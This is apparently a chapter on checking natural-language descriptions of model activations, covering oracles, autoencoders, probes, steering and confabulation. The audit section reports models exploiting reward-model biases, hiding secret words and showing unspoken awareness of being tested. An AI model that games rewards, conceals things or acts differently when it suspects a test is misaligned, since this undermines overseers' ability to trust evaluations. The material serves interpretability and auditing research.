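Frequent labels are another possible shortcut. In the training data for one adapter, 51 features shared the label "The assistant should complete a code snippet", so the adapter could lower its loss by making that phrase likely. For one feature with this label that the adapter had not trained on, it wrote "Event listener and callback function definitions in code". This description activated the feature every time, while the shared label activated it 2% of the time. Pepper and colleagues say they hand-picked this example, but they found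 30 similar extreme cases among 4,541 features of another model.

Each adapter learned the kind of label it was trained on. The Wikipedia adapter with a full matrix scored 22.1% on one set of SAE features, below the untrained method's 30.1%. Adapters trained on SAE features found at most 8.7% of the Wikipedia topics. For a vector of unknown type, the choice of training labels therefore has the same drawback as calling the vector a "word" in the template.

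Pepper and colleagues also looked for unstated steps in reasoning. When a model completes "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", it may first identify Plato. The adapter's descriptions included the unstated name for 91.0% of 500 such prompts, against 56.4% without training. But a prompt counted as a success if the name appeared in any of roughly 6,400 descriptions from different layers, positions and samples. A Wikipedia adapter also tends to name famous people, and the reader may have added "Plato" itself when the vector held only "The Republic".

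### Choosing the question

The safest questions to ask a trained reader are similar to those in its training data. For the standard oracles, that means a yes/no question about a named property, or a short open question about "the assistant". The training data are usually public, so a researcher can look for similar questions before writing a new one. But familiar questions are also the easiest to answer by recovering text from the vector, so the property should be one that the nearby words don't reveal. Comparing answers for vectors from identical words in two different contexts is a good test of whether the reader is relying on those words alone.

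Each wording needs its own positive control, as Jo's three questions showed. Given Bersia and Gaintseva's results, the control should also include the concept at issue whenever the researcher can name it, because an oracle that finds "moon" may still be unable to find "leaf".

The question should also have an answer that can be wrong. A reply to "Is the model uncertain about something?" is likely to fit almost anything. The next few lines of reasoning can show that an answer to "Is the model about to change its result?" is wrong. For open questions, a grader can check what share of unrelated texts each answer would also fit. If that share is $f$, a correct answer gives about $-\log_2 f$ bits of information. An answer that fits 80% of maths problems gives 0.3 bits, while the right word out of 20 equally likely ones gives 4.3.

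## Checking a description without asking the question again

A description can pass every wording test and still be false. When Li and colleagues' reader placed Mohammad Aziz in Pakistan, for example, paraphrasing the prompt or testing null vectors would not have revealed the mistake. Asking the same reader more questions can't expose such an error, so the remaining evidence has to come from outside the template.

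### Texts, outputs and probes

If the vector is an SAE feature, a researcher can test the description on new texts. A person or model that sees only the description predicts where the feature will be active, and the researcher compares the predictions with the feature's measured activity. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, repeat a warning from the OpenAI researchers who automated this test for neurons in GPT-2: a description can score well because it names something that merely accompanies what the feature does.

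A feature that is active on "sorry" and "unfortunately" could be labelled "apologetic words" or "the model is about to soften bad news", and both labels fit almost the same texts. "Sorry, is this seat taken?" would help to separate them, because it contains the word without the bad news. Pepper and colleagues had a model write texts to fit the description. That test can miss a different problem, a description that is too narrow. If a feature responds to all fruit, texts about apples will activate it every time, so the description "apples" will pass.

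Steering tests what the vector does to the output. The researcher writes down what should change if the description is right, adds the vector to a run or removes it, and compares the result with the effect of random vectors of the same length. In Šekrst and Geld's standard example, Claude Haiku 3.5 was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers replaced an internal "Texas" feature with one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. A failed test is harder to interpret than a successful one, since the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or strength. But a successful test may show only that the vector makes certain words more likely.

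To build a linear probe, the researcher collects vectors from the same layer for texts with and without the property, trains a classifier on some of them and tests it on the rest, preferably on texts about other topics. The result doesn't depend on the template or the reader's stock phrases. But the probe may detect something that only accompanies the property, and it can miss information that the model stores in a nonlinear form. Even a perfect probe shows only that the vector contains the information, and the model may not use that information.

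### From a vector to text and back

The remaining check is to rebuild the vector from its description. Natural language autoencoders include this check in their training, using the following loop from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues.

1. The subject model reads a text, and the researchers take its vector $h$ at one token, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network. They scale it to length 1.
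2. The reader, which starts as a copy of the subject model, receives the vector in a fixed template and writes a description $z$.
3. The reconstructor, another copy that ends at the layer where $h$ came from, reads only $z$ and produces a vector $\hat h$.
4. Training reduces the squared distance between $h$ and $\hat h$. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the reader by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely if they led to a better reconstruction.

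The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}.$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average vector. A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from plain copies of the subject model, the reader wrote nonsense, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. They therefore begin with supervised training. Claude Opus 4.5 is given a truncated text and lists the four or five features a language model would most likely use to predict what comes next. The reader is trained to produce this list from the vector, and the reconstructor is trained to do the reverse. This training alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During later training,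 a penalty keeps the reader close to this style.

At this stage Claude sees only the text, not a vector, and imagines what a model would be thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness". The reader therefore learns from Claude's guesses about a language model's internal state, which have not yet been corrected against any vector.

The fixed template describes the reader as "a meticulous AI researcher" investigating activation vectors and places the vector between two tags marked "concept". It contains no question from the user, which removes one source of variation. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the same readers to answer questions instead, simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by about 10% in either direction.

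A fixed template prevents the user's wording from affecting the description, but the model that writes the descriptions keeps the habits it learned with that template. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* shows how such habits can hide a finding. The study described the difference between a model's vectors before and after fine-tuning on harmful advice, such as risky financial tips. The descriptions typically opened with a label for genre and format, such as "Blog-style article tone", and mentioned the subject of the fine-tuning only in passing. The agent assigned to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning mistook these recurring labels for the main signal. Reading descriptions of a few dozen unrelated vectors first would show which phrases to discount.

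### What a good reconstruction proves

In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, Chalnev (2026) independently developed a similar method and found that a description could pick out the right vector among 1,000 in 95.7% of cases. Yet linear probes classified the same vectors better than the descriptions did. A description can evidently identify a vector and still omit or misstate a property the vector carries.

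Šekrst and Geld explain why, using an argument rather than new experiments. Suppose a description reads, "This state is active on words like 'sorry', and it is the model deciding to soften bad news." The first half may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right region of the vector space. If so, deleting the second half, or replacing it with a false purpose whose wording leads to the same region, would not change the score. Reconstruction tests whether a description identifies the vector, and a description can do that without correctly explaining what the vector does.

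Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to measure this gap on one released autoencoder for Qwen2.5 7B. The test passes a candidate description through the reconstructor and computes the cosine between the result and the real vector. The reader's own description scored higher than descriptions of other vectors in all 320 comparisons. Another model then wrote versions of it with a single claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright". The original scored higher than these only 60.2% of the time, with a 95% interval from 47% to 73%, which is compatible with guessing.

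This is unsurprising given the geometry. The reconstruction already misses the real vector by about 22 degrees, and changing one token moves it by about 1.6 degrees, almost at a right angle to the existing error. By Pythagoras, the new error is about $\sqrt{22^2+1.6^2} \approx 22.06$ degrees. The measured increase was also 0.06 degrees for a rival description with one claim changed, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim added 1.78 degrees. Changing a claim but keeping the wording therefore gave a better score than keeping the claims but changing the wording.

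Denamganaï's 60.2% is a less reliable measure of truth than it appears, because the test assumes that the reader's original description is true. In other measurements of what seems to be the same autoencoder, the source text didn't support most of its claims. Some rival descriptions may therefore have replaced one false claim with another, and no score could rank those two claims correctly. The tiny angles don't depend on that assumption, so they are the stronger reason to distrust reconstruction as a test of single claims.

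Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already tried deleting claims one at a time. Removing a true claim about the source text damaged the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to verify individual claims. Two other patterns are more useful. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than names and quotations, and claims that recurred at several of the last ten tokens were more likely to be true. But recurrence has the same weakness as agreement between paraphrases, because a reader can repeat a claim it habitually makes at every token.

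### Turning a description into an intervention

The reconstructor also makes steering easier. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ends in "grab it". At the line break, the description mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. They edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They used the difference between the two resulting vectors as a steering direction and added it only at the line break. When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the verses were odd.

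This shows that the reconstructor can turn words into directions that affect the model. It is weaker evidence that the original vector contained a rabbit, because a "mouse" direction might produce mice wherever somebody adds it. A useful control would be to make the same kind of edit to a claim known to be false. If that edit steers just as well, successful steering is little evidence that the original description was correct.

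A second experiment avoids part of this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token and steered the model with the difference between the vectors for the two versions. The model then gave odd answers more often than it did when steered with a random vector. The edit didn't name a number, so it can't have worked simply by making a named number more likely. Šekrst and Geld object that the model may have responded to the added vector as it would to a new instruction, which would leave open whether the original state was a belief about rewards. The behaviour was also fragile, and it didn't seem to replicate with the public version of the model.

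### More useful and less reliable

Reconstruction training did not reduce the rate of false claims in two studies, even though true claims help reconstruction more. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly flat. Lek, Xia and colleagues retrained autoencoders for three open models and found that it rose (*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, 2026).

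They used one language model in three roles. In the first, it read only the description and answered questions about the source text and about what came next. In the second, it also read the source text and checked each claim in the description. In the third, it counted writing defects. To test for specific information, they also compared descriptions of closely matched texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". Before reconstruction training, the right answer was typically about two to three times as likely with the matching description as with the other one. After a few hundred training steps, it was three to eleven times as likely.

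The descriptions had become more informative but less reliable. Lek and colleagues report correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 between FVE and an index of confabulation that gives equal weight to unsupported claims and writing defects. Most of the index's rise must come from the writing defects, which roughly doubled, whereas the share of unsupported claims rose by at most 11 percentage points during reconstruction training. That share ended at 78% to 84%, so about two-thirds or more of the claims were already unsupported after the initial training on Claude's summaries.

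An unsupported claim can also be true. The judge compares claims with the text before the token, so a correct report that the model plans to write "rabbit" could count as unsupported. But many errors are inventions. In one example, the text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description contains the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell instead.

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to what the reward can't measure. Suppose a vector points up, down, left or right with equal probability, and a description says only "horizontal". This rules out half the possibilities, but the average of left and right is zero, so the reconstructor has no better single guess than before. In general, if $\mu(z)$ is the average of the vectors compatible with description $z$, the lowest possible error is

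$$\min_{\|u\|=1} \mathbb{E}\big[\|h-u\|^2 \mid z\big] = 2 - 2\,\|\mu(z)\|.$$

In the example, that is 2 with or without the description, so the reader earns nothing for "horizontal".

Flow-NLA, an alternative to ordinary reconstruction training, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the vector along with the description. If the noisy copy could be either "right" or "up", the word "horizontal" shows that it is "right". The reader's reward depends on how well the description helps remove the noise, summed over many noise levels. In the idealised example, the reward for "horizontal" is now about $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ higher than for an uninformative description. The table compares the two methods.

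| | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 12B | Apertus 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the text, % correct | 79.7 → 80.3 | 84.2 → 83.8 | 77.5 → 78.4 |
| Predicting the model's response type, score | 74.9 → 72.9 | 82.4 → 84.8 | 73.6 → 69.6 |
| Unsupported claims, % | 83.7 → 71.9 | 77.8 → 60.8 | 81.3 → 72.8 |
| Writing defects per description | 1.63 → 0.99 | 1.38 → 0.89 | 1.50 → 0.75 |

Unsupported claims fell by 9 to 17 points with little loss of usefulness. But most claims still lack support, and the new reward doesn't check them against the text either. Lek and colleagues also caution that differences in how they ran the systems limit how much of the improvement they can attribute to the reward.

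Zhao and colleagues directly reward accuracy about the source text. For each vector, they sample eight reconstructions of the text from their reader and train it to favor the better ones. The score combines the gist, the details, and the overlap in names and numbers, so an invented date lowers it. For Llama 3.1 8B, four rounds of this training raised the overall score from 0.458 to 0.608. Zhao and colleagues also report far fewer invented patient names on clinical summaries, a kind of text outside the training data.

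That remedy works because the source text provides a right answer. A claim about what the model plans or suspects usually has no such text to compare it with. Lek and colleagues also warn that training against the source would steer descriptions away from information that only the vector contains.

### What the descriptions have found

Despite these errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report several findings from audits of Claude that they confirmed by other means. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript, the descriptions referred to Russian before the user had mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions referred to the language of the reply well before the reply began and hardly referred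 to other languages. This led the team to look for, and find, training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the sum beforehand and relied on its own answer. An attribution graph, which estimates how internal features contribute to an output, supported this explanation.

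The evidence on hidden awareness of being tested is less direct. The researchers described 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if any description clearly referred to a test. Among 50 ordinary sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, they flagged two, both about designing evaluations. The share of flagged responses exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test in writing. The share also changed as expected when the researchers steered the model towards or away from awareness, and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing artificial-looking prompts would behave the same way. The experiments show that the descriptions track something related to testing, but they don't establish that the model believes it is being tested.

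In an auditing exercise, agents investigated a version of Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit known biases in the system that scored its training responses. Agents with an autoencoder could identify this root cause without access to the training data, which agents with SAEs didn't reliably do. However, the reader started as a copy of the audited model and had the same knowledge in its weights, so it may have supplied the words "known reward model biases" itself. The description is still useful for finding out what the audited model has learned, but it doesn't show that the model was representing those biases at that token.

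*Verbalizing Activation Differences* avoids this problem by using readers built on the original models to examine copies that were each trained to hide a secret word. The readers had no prior information about which word each copy was hiding, yet their descriptions included it for most copies. Most of the words also appeared much more often in descriptions of the right copy than in descriptions of the others. The main exception was "book", which appeared for every copy. On the harder task of identifying harmful fine-tuning, the autoencoder averaged 2.67 on a scale from 1 to 5. Activation oracles scored 3.18, a method that needs no training scored 3.55, and an agent that could only question the models scored 1.80.

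### A worked decision

Suppose a shop's assistant model refuses a refund, and the description of its last vector before the reply is "complaint about a late parcel; the assistant suspects that the customer is lying". The customer's message confirms that the complaint is about a late parcel. The claim that the assistant suspects a lie needs outside evidence. Three checks of that claim give the following invented results.

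| Check | What the researcher does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Replace "lying" with "honest" and rebuild the vector | Cosine with the real vector falls from 0.90 to 0.89 |
| Probe | Train on labelled honest and fraudulent complaints | 92% correct on new complaints; labels this vector "fraudulent" |
| Steering | Add the "honest" minus "lying" direction before the reply | Refusals go from 80 to 78 in 100 replies, as with random vectors |

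The reconstruction result deserves little weight, because a drop of 0.01 could reflect only the change of wording. The researcher should compare it with the drops caused by harmless changes of the same length.

The probe suggests that the vector carries cues typical of fraudulent complaints, while the steering test found no sign that the refusal depends on them. Both results can be true, but the researcher should check each before accepting it. If most fraudulent complaints in the training set lacked an order number, the probe may have learned to detect the missing number, so it needs testing on honest complaints without one. The steering direction needs a positive control, such as a system prompt that tells the assistant to refuse refunds only to customers who lie. If steering reduces refusals there but not in the original case, suspicion is probably not the main cause of the original refusal.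 If it reduces them in neither case, the test is inconclusive.

If the probe passes its checks and the positive control works, the auditor should record that the vector carries cues associated with fraud and that steering against them did not affect the refusal. The auditor should leave out the word "suspects" and look for another cause of the refusal, perhaps a refund deadline in the system prompt.

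If the disagreement ran the other way, with steering cutting refusals to 30 and a well-tested probe finding no sign of fraud in the vector, the "honest" direction would clearly be able to change the model's decision. But the claim that this vector contained a suspicion would still have no support, because the researcher added that direction, using words from the description.
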